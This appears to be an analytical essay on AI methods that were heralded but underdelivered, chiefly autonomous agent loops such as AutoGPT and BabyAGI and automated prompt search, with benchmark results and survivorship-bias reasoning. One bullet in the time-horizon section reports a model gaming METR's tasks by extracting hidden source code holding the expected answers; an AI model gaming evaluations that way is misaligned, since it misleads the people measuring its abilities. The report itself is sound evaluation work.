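# AI methods that promised large gains and fell short, and what forgetting them does to forecasts of new breakthroughs

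## The list of AI breakthroughs and what it leaves out

Progress in artificial intelligence comes partly from bigger computers and bigger collections of data, and partly from new methods. Histories of the field usually present the methods as a short series of discoveries, each of which made a new generation of systems possible. The essayist Scott Alexander gives such a series in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). It has six landmarks on the road to the systems behind today's chatbots:

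| Date | Landmark | What the term means |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks | Programs made of many simple connected units, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections |
| 1967 | Multi-layer perceptron | A neural network whose units stand in layers, each layer feeding the next |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning | Training networks of many layers on large amounts of data |
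| 2017 | Transformer, large language model | A network design that relates each piece of a text to the other pieces, and the text-producing models that use it |
| 2022 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, chatbots | Further training in which people's rankings of answers steer the model |
| 2024 | Chain of thought, test-time compute | Having a model write out intermediate steps, and so spend more computation, before it answers |

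Alexander estimates the wait for the next discovery as large as one on the list from the time since that discovery. The transformer was introduced nine years ago, so he estimates a wait of about nine more years. The estimate supports an argument that human-level AI could arrive fairly soon even if it needs a discovery nobody has made yet.

Every entry on the list worked. Alexander had no reason to include methods that didn't, because the list traces what led to present systems. But researchers, companies and commentators have also announced methods that would now rank near the transformer if their predictions had been right, and a reader who knows the field only through such lists won't learn about them. Whether this omission makes a forecast less accurate depends on what the forecaster infers from the list.

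The list also dates some methods by when they were proposed and others by when they succeeded, so any waiting time computed from it mixes the two. Alexander dates the transformer to its invention, and notes that ChatGPT made it a commercial success five years later. Chain of thought is dated to 2024, the year of OpenAI's first reasoning model, but Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) had already included it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a survey of ways to improve trained models.

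### Language models in training and in use

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. The pieces are tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. In an example from *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025), the word "unbelievable" might become "un", "believe" and "able". The RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to an online textbook, give the probability of a whole text as a product, with one factor for each token:

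P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Suppose "un" has a probability of 0.001 at some point in a text, "believe" has a probability of 0.05 after "un", and "able" has a probability of 0.8 after both. The whole word then has a probability of 0.00004. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities for the next token.

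A model gets its abilities in training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in the network. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Shorter rounds of training follow, including reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Anthropic's *Glossary* explains, people rank two or more texts and the model learns to prefer the kind they ranked higher. For reasoning models, much of the score comes from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests.

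A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed after training, so anything a user wants the model to use has to go into the prompt, the text that the model receives and continues. A prompt can hold instructions, a question, worked examples, documents and the conversation so far. The model stores nothing between exchanges. A chatbot seems to remember the previous question because its software sends the earlier messages again.

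A model's context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that it can take in at once. Anthropic compares it to a "working memory". According to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), context windows have grown from a few thousand tokens to as many as one million in Google's Gemini models. A token in Anthropic's Claude is about 3.5 English characters, and at that rate a million tokens would be roughly as long as *War and Peace*.

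Developers can also build a scaffold around a language model, which is software that prompts the model repeatedly, gives it tools and stores its results. For example, if a user wants a train ticket, the scaffold sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model responds by requesting a timetable search. The scaffold runs the search and sends the result back to the model in a new prompt. The model's weights do not change, but the combination can do things that a single prompt and response cannot.

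### Heralded methods, survivorship bias and two rates

A method addition is a new technique, in training or in use, that makes existing models more capable. There are a great many. Davidson and colleagues sort those applied after pretraining into five groups: tools such as a web browser, better prompts, scaffolds, methods for generating several solutions and choosing among them, and methods for producing better data for further training. A paradigm addition is a method addition so large that later histories count it as a new stage of AI progress. Alexander's six landmarks are paradigm additions.

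That category can be filled only in hindsight, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know how often bold predictions come true. A more useful category is the heralded method, one that prominent researchers, companies or commentators publicly expected to bring large gains before the results were in. One can list heralded methods without knowing how any of them turned out, though in practice this takes some discipline because the disappointing ones are harder to remember.

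Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that succeeded while the failed ones are missing from the record. The usual example is the statistician Abraham Wald's work on American aircraft in the Second World War. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a reprint of his wartime memoranda, works through a hypothetical mission in which 400 planes set out and 359 return, with 78 hits on their fuselages and 39 on their engines. The engines make up 27% of the surface but show 19% of the hits, because planes with damaged engines tended not to come back. Wald's method estimates that a single hit has a 0.39 chance of downing the plane if it strikes the engines and a 0.05 chance if it strikes the fuselage. In the popular version, Wald then tells the military to armour the engines. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found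 no such advice in the memoranda, though a later note by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis confirms the reasoning.

Wald's calculation needed the damage on the returning planes, the number of planes that had set out, and an independent estimate of where bullets would land. Wald shows that the estimate was necessary because the survivors' damage alone cannot determine both where planes were hit and how deadly the hits were. Nobody keeps a comparable record of AI methods when they are first proposed.

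Forgetting the methods that fell short distorts estimates of the hit rate much more than estimates of the arrival rate. The hit rate is the share of heralded methods that deliver, and the arrival rate is the number that deliver per year. Suppose twenty methods are heralded in a decade and four deliver, so the hit rate is 20% and the arrival rate is 0.4 a year. A historian who has forgotten all sixteen disappointments will put the hit rate at 100%, but will still get the arrival rate right because it depends only on the number of successes.

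### Measuring the size of a gain

Researchers report the benefits of their methods in units that are hard to compare, such as percentage points on a mathematics test or fewer false statements per answer. These benefits can be compared by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) would have to grow to produce the same improvement without the method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain for an old method A and a new method A′. If training with A′ and compute C/f(C) gives the same performance as training with A and compute C, then f(C) is the gain.

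Suppose the old method needs 10²¹ arithmetic operations to score 60% on a test, and the new one needs 2 × 10²⁰. The new method needs a fifth of the compute, so f(10²¹) = 5.

Davidson and colleagues had earlier estimated the same quantity by working in the opposite direction. They take a model with training compute C, add the method, note the score, and estimate the compute C′ that a model without the method would need to match it. The gain is C′/C. In the example, C is 2 × 10²⁰ and C′ is 10²¹, so the gain is again 5.

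The gain is written as f(C) because it can change with scale. A method might be worth a factor of 2 in a small experiment and a factor of 5 in a large training run, so the small experiment would understate the gain at scale. The opposite can also happen. And f(C) need not exist at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that if one method levels off below the performance that the other reaches, no finite amount of compute will make them equal.

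Davidson and colleagues warn that a factor of 5 on one test does not make a method as useful as five times the training compute, because extra compute tends to help with everything, whereas learning to use a calculator helps with sums. The factor also leaves out the compute needed to run the method, and some methods multiply the compute used for every answer. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They took their performance figures from other papers, mostly those that introduced the methods, and a method that brought no gain is not very likely to have such a paper.

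### When a method has underdelivered

It is easy to call a method disappointing in retrospect, so the claim needs a test. A method underdelivered if it produced much less than its proponents predicted, by a stated date and on a stated measure. Besides the date and measure, applying this test requires establishing who the proponents were, what they promised, and against what baseline.

It matters who made the promise, because almost any technique has an enthusiast somewhere. A forecast by a leading researcher, or by a company selling the product, is evidence that informed people expected a large gain, unlike an excited post from an anonymous account. The promise also needs a date, because without one no method can ever fail. Proponents often give none, or say "soon", so whoever does the scoring has to choose a date and say so. The measure is often missing as well. "Will transform office work"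 is too vague to check, but a scorer can measure the share of realistic office tasks that a system completes without help, which seems a fair reading of what the speaker meant.

Choosing the baseline causes the most trouble. The natural comparison is between the same model with and without the method, at the same running cost. Comparing last year's system with this year's is misleading because the underlying model has usually improved too, and the method gets credit for that improvement. Running costs should match for a similar reason. If a scaffold calls the model fifty times for each task, a fair comparison gives the bare model fifty attempts and a sensible way of picking the best.

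A method that falls short of what was predicted may still have done some good. Suppose a company announces in 2023 that a technique will halve its assistant's errors within a year. The errors might not fall at all. They might fall by a tenth, which is much less than promised but perhaps still worth the expense. Or they might barely change in 2024 and then halve in 2026, after developers have changed how they train the underlying model.

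That last outcome, a gain that came years later through another change, is the hardest to score. The gain missed its predicted date, but users in 2026 have what the company described. If the product still uses the technique, removing it and measuring again would show how much it contributes. Calling all three outcomes "failure" would lump early ideas in with wrong ones and make the record of heralded methods look worse than it is.

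Four heralded methods are good cases for the test, and all of them change the text a model receives when someone uses it. In autonomous agent loops, which the programs AutoGPT and BabyAGI made famous in 2023, a model breaks a goal into tasks, carries them out with tools and receives its own results as the next prompt, with little or no human help. Automated prompt search uses a program to try many versions of a prompt on sample problems and keep the one that scores best. Retrieval-augmented generation fetches relevant documents and places them in the prompt before the model answers. Its advocates hoped it would cure hallucination, in which a model presents false or unsupported statements as fact. Very long context windows promised a kind of memory, since a user could put whole books, code collections or months of correspondence into the prompt.

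## Autonomous agent loops: AutoGPT and BabyAGI

On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the game designer Toran Bruce Richards uploaded Auto-GPT to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The program let GPT-4 work towards a goal without a person writing each new prompt. Around the same time, Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the venture capital firm Untapped Capital, was trying to get GPT-4 to run a whole start-up by itself. He posted a prototype online, and a friend called it BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual work a person can. Kahn (2023) told this story in *Fortune* on 15 April, in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* By then, other developers had made their own versions, and "AutoGPT" had become a name for all programs of this kind.

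### One cycle of AutoGPT

Both programs are scaffolds around GPT-4. In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Chen went through the code of several such agents for the venture capital firm Sequoia and found it straightforward. In Chen's example, a user wants a birthday party for a daughter who likes unicorns, and one cycle of AutoGPT goes as follows.

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the goal, a list of commands that the software can carry out (search the web, write a file, run some code), and as much of the record of earlier cycles as fits in the context window.
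2. GPT-4 answers in a fixed format that ordinary software can read. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, list the headings it has to fill in: Thoughts, Reasoning, Plan and Criticism. Under Criticism the model comments on its own proposal. The answer also names one command, perhaps a web search for party decorations.
3. In the version that Chen read, the scaffold can send the proposed command back to GPT-4 in a second prompt, which asks whether it is good or bad and why.
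4. The scaffold runs the command.
5. It adds the result to the record, and may also save it in an outside database, from which later prompts can draw.
6. It pauses so that the user can approve or comment, unless the user has switched the pause off, and the cycle starts again.

Nothing in the cycle guarantees that a command makes sense. In Chen's test, GPT-4 proposed to begin by reading a file called "daughter_preferences.txt", which did not exist.

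AutoGPT has the model write a new plan in every reply, while BabyAGI keeps a queue of tasks outside the model. In each cycle, BabyAGI takes the first task in the queue and has GPT-4 carry it out. It then prompts GPT-4 to write new tasks based on the result, and prompts it again to sort the queue by priority. As Kahn notes, Nakajima's original version didn't act on its own replies. GPT-4 "carried out" a task by writing text about it. Other developers soon connected the queue to tools.

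### What people expected in spring 2023

GitHub users can star a project, and the number of stars is the usual measure of interest in it. By Chen's account, AutoGPT was one of the fastest-growing projects in the site's history. Within weeks it had more stars than PyTorch, a standard toolkit for training neural networks, and more than the programming language Python. But starring a project takes almost no effort and is a sign only of curiosity.

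The promises were large but mostly informal. Kahn wrote that BabyAGI could plan and run a campaign to gain Twitter followers, or create and run a content marketing business. People posted videos of agents looking for sales prospects or writing and debugging software. Kahn thought the free programs might threaten Adept AI and Inflection AI, which were building commercial assistants and had raised $415 million and $225 million. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that such agents were "potentially much more powerful" than language models alone. The investor Nathan Benaich saw "an exciting opportunity" but wanted to know how robust the agents would be once the public gave them unusual tasks.

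People who looked closely at the results were less impressed. In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the program had so far accomplished "Nothing, absolutely nothing", though he acknowledged that some users had found it handy for market research. AutoGPT strayed from its tasks, got stuck in loops and left work half finished. Chen compared the agents to new business graduates, good at describing plausible solutions but poor at executing them. One agent got a permission error when it tried to open a tweet and failed to identify logging in as a possible fix.

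Yet Mowshowitz expected the trouble to pass. He called the endless circling "easy enough to fix" and thought it reasonable to expect several large jumps in capability as developers improved the parts. He predicted that the agents would remain severely limited in the short term but perform much better with the next generation of models. His rough guess was that important economic effects would begin when agents had a model like GPT-4.5, or else in about a year. Chen also concluded that truly autonomous agents would have to wait for better models.

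AutoGPT only just qualifies as a heralded method, because the named experts hedged and the boldest claims came from demonstrations and journalism about them. Mowshowitz's "something like a year" is the closest anyone came to giving a date, so spring 2024 is a reasonable deadline.

### GAIA: the loop against the bare model

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) offered a broad test well before that deadline. Its 466 questions are simple for people but tedious, such as how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial according to a government website. Each has one short correct answer, so a program can mark it. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps, Level 2 questions need several tools and roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions can need any number of either. Craig Swift, one of the paper's six authors, worked at AutoGPT.

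| System | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245 questions) | Level 3 (75 questions) | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 0.24 |
| AutoGPT, running GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 |
| Humans | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |

Mialon and colleagues write that AutoGPT gave disappointing results at Level 2 "and even Level 1 compared to GPT4 without plugins". But in their own results, AutoGPT scored higher at Level 1, with 14.4% against 9.1% for plain GPT-4. The difference is about eight questions, so it could be luck. At Level 2, AutoGPT answered one of 245 questions correctly, while plain GPT-4 averaged about six.

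When the levels are weighted by their number of questions, AutoGPT answered about 22 of 466 questions correctly (4.7%) and plain GPT-4 about 20 (4.2%). AutoGPT scored only slightly higher despite having a web browser and taking forty times as long on an easy question. It was also slower than the paid human annotators. In the same running time, plain GPT-4 could have tried each question many times.

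With plugins, GPT-4 answered about 68 questions, three times as many as AutoGPT. Plugins were ChatGPT add-ons that could browse the web, read files or do calculations. For each question, the experimenters chose either ChatGPT's code-running mode or up to three plugins that looked useful. The same model could evidently use tools well when a person selected them, but it lost most of that benefit when it had to select them itself and keep going. AutoGPT had underdelivered on this measure by November 2023, though Mialon and colleagues suspect that its prompts and settings were partly to blame, and they call their plugin score an upper estimate because a person did the choosing.

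### WebShop and ALFWorld: one loop, several models

Yang and colleagues had already kept the loop fixed and changed the model inside it, using two simulated environments. WebShop is a copy of an online shop with 1.18 million real products. A typical instruction is to buy a folding storage box in faux leather with given dimensions, and a purchase counts only if the product, attributes, options and price all match. ALFWorld is a set of household chores in text form, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. The team ran only the first 50 WebShop instructions to save money, and used 134 ALFWorld games.

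| System | WebShop success | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| Loop with Vicuna | 0% | 0% |
| Loop with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| Loop with Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| Loop with GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| Small model trained for the task | 22.7% | 30.6% |

Vicuna, a small open model, couldn't produce replies in the required format, so the scaffold had nothing to run. Of the 134 household games, GPT-3.5 finished 10, first-generation Claude 11, and GPT-4 65. Yang and colleagues noticed that the weaker models had trouble with knowledge left implicit in the instructions, such as how to heat a mug. On WebShop, GPT-4 made 12 correct purchases, compared with 6 for GPT-3.5 and 7 for Claude. These differences are smaller, and they are less certain because the test had only 50 instructions.

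The last row of the table gives the scores of models that learned these tasks by imitating demonstrations. The loop with GPT-4 beat them without such training and with fewer steps allowed. This is a real achievement and a better result than GAIA would suggest. But the environments offer only a handful of actions, while AutoGPT's users were using it on the open internet. Even in the shop, about two thirds of GPT-4's purchases were wrong.

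### Compounding error

Why would a model that was so impressive in conversation do so badly in a loop? Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose that a task has n steps, that each succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, and that a single failure ruins the task. The probability of finishing is then

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent with a 95% chance of success at each step usually fails at long tasks. It completes a twenty-step task about 36% of the time, compared with about 82% if the chance per step is 99%. A chatbot that gives good replies 95% of the time seems excellent, because the user sees one reply at a time and can ignore a bad one.

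Setting pⁿ to one half gives the length of task that an agent completes half the time:

n = ln 2 / (−ln p) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

This is about 14 steps at p = 0.95, 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999. Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets the loop handle tasks about ten times as long. An improvement in the model that is hardly noticeable in conversation can therefore change which tasks the same loop can handle.

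The formula assumes that every error is fatal, which is too pessimistic. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used language models to search the logs of agent runs for specific behaviours. On two of their tests, one about writing scientific code and one about reproducing published research, agents had at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they solved the task. Runs in which an agent repaired an error were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed. Runs in which it checked its work, by writing a test for its code or comparing search results, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. These are correlations, and easy tasks may also have errors that are easy to repair, but they are hard to reconcile with the formula's assumption.

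To add repair to the formula, suppose an agent notices a failed step with probability d and then retries it once. The chance of getting past the step rises from p to p + (1 − p) × d × p. With p = 0.95 and d = 0.8, this is 0.988, and the chance of completing a twenty-step task rises from 36% to about 79%. Cutting the error rate to a fifth, from 5% to 1% per step, would help only slightly more.

AutoGPT's self-criticism was supposed to do this job, but GPT-4 was reviewing its own proposals with no new information. When it did get outside information, such as the permission error on Twitter, it often couldn't use it. So d in the formula was probably low.

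Errors can also make further errors more likely, and then the formula is too optimistic. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested models on a long but trivial task, giving them the plan and all the knowledge they needed so that they could fail only in execution. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the prompt. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. AutoGPT put its own history, including its mistakes, into every prompt, and GPT-4 was not a reasoning model.

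### Training on whole tasks

OpenAI tuned GPT-4 mainly to give good replies in conversation. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models on whole tasks. The model works inside a scaffold, taking perhaps forty steps to read files, edit code and run it. An automatic check then scores the whole run, for instance 1 if the project's tests pass and 0 if they don't. The model learns useful habits, such as rereading an error message and trying something else. Chen's 2023 wish list included a version of this idea, training models on records of agents at work.

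Reinforcement learning suits software because a computer can run a program's tests thousands of times at little cost. The finished agent can also use failing tests to detect when a step went wrong. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, and adds that the method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

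### Time horizons from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to agents. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time people took. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent itself usually needs much less time.

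GPT-4, the model inside AutoGPT, has an estimated horizon of about four minutes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached around 110 minutes. The paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which correspond to p and d in the formulas above. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Later estimates are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its task collection contains few tasks that long.

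In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newest evaluations, which include much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 600 times GPT-4's time horizon of four minutes. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

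There are several reasons not to take the factor of 600 literally:

- The early gains were easier to make. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are factors of ten.
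- The human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in them could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time held up much better and moved by less than 10% in every variation.
- Models sometimes cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited flaws in the tasks more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same scaffold, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon depends heavily on how one counts such runs.

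METR's data also show a weakness in the formula pⁿ, under which failure is a matter of bad luck at some step. GPT-5 made repeated attempts at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failure were just bad luck, results would be mixed on nearly all tasks of a given length, so some tasks were apparently beyond GPT-5 however often it tried.

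The tasks are also tidy, with clear instructions and automatic marking. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style projections with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At a success rate of 80%, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. According to Faisal's account of the same comparison, the observed horizons were about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. Nakajima's original aim was an agent that could run a business on its own, and such an agent would have to do a good deal of this untidy work.

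### The Ralph loop

In July 2025 the programmer Geoffrey Huntley described a loop even cruder than AutoGPT and named it Ralph, after Ralph Wiggum, the dim but cheerful boy in *The Simpsons*. Its one-line script starts a coding agent with the contents of a text file as its prompt, then restarts it with the same file each time it stops, for as long as the user lets it run. Ralph has no task queue, separate critic or memory database. Every pass begins with an empty conversation, so the agent learns what earlier passes did from the code, any notes left in the project's files and the history of changes.

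Huntley used Ralph to build a new programming language. The technique spread among programmers over the following months, and Anthropic released a version as an add-on for its coding agent, Claude Code. The add-on can stop after a set number of passes or when the model's output indicates that the work is done.

GPT-4 in such a loop would very likely have repeated its mistakes until the money ran out. With a stronger model, each pass has a fair chance of improving the project slightly, and the tests catch many of the passes that make it worse. Starting each pass with an empty conversation may also help if, as Sinha and colleagues found, earlier mistakes in the prompt lead to new ones. But most of the evidence for Ralph comes from enthusiastic users, and people left with a ruined project and a large bill have less reason to write about it. Ralph also relies on more scaffolding than it appears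 to, because the coding agent it restarts has its own inner loop of commands and results, and professional engineers have put a lot of work into that agent.

### Does the gain belong to the loop or to the model?

Ralph's success could mean that Richards and Nakajima had the right idea two years early. It could also mean that models have improved enough for almost any loop to work, in which case AutoGPT deserves little credit. Deciding between these explanations requires experiments that vary the model and the scaffold separately.

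A better model can greatly improve results even when the scaffold stays the same. In ALFWorld, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised the success rate from 7.5% to 48.5%. METR's time horizons provide similar evidence over a longer period. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran most of the models in the same scaffold, so improvements to the loop can't account for most of the growth. The comparison is less controlled for recent models, because METR now picks a suitable scaffold for each one.

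Changing the scaffold around a fixed model has had mixed effects. Yang and colleagues added suggestions from the small task-trained model to the prompt. In ALFWorld, this raised GPT-4's score only from 48.5% to 51.5% and lowered GPT-3.5's. On WebShop, five suggestions at each step raised GPT-3.5's score from 12% to 23%, about what GPT-4 achieved without help. But the small model scored 22.7% on its own, so GPT-3.5 may have done little more than copy it.

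Kapoor and colleagues provide much more data, from 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, they ran the same models in a scaffold designed for the task and in a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing research papers and 11 of 12 on fixing software faults, though it usually cost more. On a test of web browsing, Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI's models in the other. Two combinations of model and scaffold whose accuracy differed by only two percentage points cost $171 and $1,577 to run. The scaffold clearly still matters, and the advantage of specialised scaffolds counts against AutoGPT in particular, which was promoted as a general loop that could attempt anything. Mowshowitz had predicted in 2023 that the successful agents would be "less universal, less auto, and more bounded".

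These experiments don't show what a model would do without a loop, because every agent in them ran in one. Without a scaffold to run its commands, even the best model of 2026 can't execute a test or read the error message. The loop and the model depend on each other, so their contributions can't simply be added. A loop added very little to GPT-3.5 and not much to GPT-4 on open-ended questions, but it is indispensable to GPT-6 Astra. In terms of compute-equivalent gain, f(C) was close to 1 for the models of 2023 and larger for later ones.

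The second reading also leaves out how the models improved. Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks needs a loop in which the model can act, so the loop is part of both the training and the product. This supports the general idea of the loop, which is older than AutoGPT. Chen describes AutoGPT as a modified version of ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. Richards and Nakajima mostly added the open-ended goal, the written self-criticism, the task queue and the database. Ralph uses almost none of these. The loop seems to have been a good idea that came before the models could use it, and most of the gain since then seems to have come from training.

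Mialon and colleagues recorded the exact version of AutoGPT that scored 0.4% on the Level 2 questions, which makes a more direct experiment possible. After some repairs to its connection code, someone could rerun that version with a 2026 model, compare it with the same model in a modern scaffold, and see how much of the difference remains.

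## Automated search for better prompts

Small changes in the wording of a prompt can make a large difference to a language model's accuracy. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested PaLM 2-L, a Google model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They varied the sentence that began the model's answers. It got 71.8% of the problems right with "Let's think step by step.", 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together." and only 49.4% with a sentence that combined the two.

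Differences like these are hard to predict, so people who write prompts work largely by trial and error. Starting in 2022, several research groups had language models do this work instead. They hoped to get much better results without changing a model's weights, so the method would also work on commercial models whose weights are secret.

### The search algorithm

A typical search goes as follows.

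1. A language model reads a few solved examples of the task and proposes candidate prompts.
2. The search program runs the target model with each candidate on a small set of questions with known answers, and records the score.
3. It keeps the best candidates and drops the rest.
4. A language model writes variants of the survivors, and the search returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The search looks for the prompt p that maximises the average score on the sample:

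p* = argmaxₚ (1/n) × Σᵢ f(p, qᵢ, aᵢ)

Here n is the number of questions, qᵢ is a question and aᵢ is its correct answer. The function f is usually 1 if the model answers correctly with prompt p and 0 if it doesn't. The user wants the prompt with the highest average f over all questions of this kind, including new ones, and the sample average is only an estimate of that.

### Automatic Prompt Engineer, OPRO and Promptbreeder

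*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which by default generates about 50 prompts, scores them and returns the best. Its prompts did at least as well as human annotators' prompts on all 24 simple language tasks tested, such as putting a noun into the plural. The average score, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters, was 0.81 for APE and 0.75 for the annotators. APE also matched or beat the standard human prompt on 17 of 21 harder tasks.

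Step 4 was nearly useless for APE. The best prompt usually stayed the same after further rounds, and Zhou and colleagues switched the rounds off by default. They also found that an incomplete score can reward unhelpful prompts. When they searched for prompts that made a model more truthful, some of the winners led it to answer "No comment", which is never false but gives no information.

Yang, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the model that writes the prompts more information. Their method, OPRO, shows it the 20 best prompts so far, in ascending order of score, with their scores and three sample questions. The model then writes eight new prompts, and the cycle repeats up to 200 times. At step 107, the search found its most famous prompt, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for PaLM 2-L, which had only been pretrained, and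 text-bison, a related model that Google had trained to follow instructions.

| Prompt | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 56.8% |
| "Let's solve the problem." | 60.8% | 59.1% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% | 64.4% |
| The prompt that APE had found | 58.8% | 65.6% |
| Best OPRO prompt for each model | 80.2% | 68.5% |

OPRO's prompts beat the best human prompt by about 8 points for PaLM 2-L and 4 for text-bison. On 23 varied reasoning tasks, they beat "Let's think step by step." by more than 5 points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison. The largest gains were around 50 points. Unlike APE, OPRO needed repeated rounds. When the researchers asked for 50 prompts at once on GSM8K, none beat the starting prompt.

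*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), also from Google DeepMind, describes a search method modelled on biological evolution. The method keeps a population of 50 units, each with two prompts for the task and a "mutation prompt", an instruction for rewriting them. It compares pairs of units on 100 random questions and replaces the loser with a rewritten copy of the winner. It also rewrites the mutation prompts themselves. Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, and the winning prompt was the single word "SOLUTION". On a test of recognising hate speech, it scored 89%, against 80% for a one-sentence prompt written by a person.

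Fernando and colleagues made the boldest forecast of the three groups, though they gave no date. They described "an exciting future" of systems that improve themselves through language, and expected that the approach "will likely continue to scale with ever larger and more capable LLMs".

### Selection noise

The winner of a prompt search tends to look better than it is. Suppose a prompt has a true accuracy of p and the search scores it on n questions. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured and the true accuracy, is

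SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 50, the standard error is 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points. Suppose a search scores 50 prompts that are all 70% accurate. The best of 50 independent scores will be, on average, about 2.25 standard errors, or nearly 15 points, above the true accuracy. The winning prompt will then appear to be about 85% accurate, even though it is no better than the other 49.

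A common approximation to the expected excess for k prompts is SE × √(2 ln k). It is somewhat too high (for 50 prompts it gives 2.8 standard errors instead of 2.25), but it shows that the excess grows very slowly with the number of prompts and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. The excess is also smaller if prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, because their scores then differ less by luck.

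For each of the 23 reasoning tasks, OPRO searched for prompts using at most 50 questions. A search of 200 steps with eight prompts per step produces 1,600 candidates. If all of them had the same true accuracy and their scores were independent, the highest score would overstate that accuracy by about 22 percentage points. Yang, Wang and colleagues report that accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher on the search questions than on new ones.

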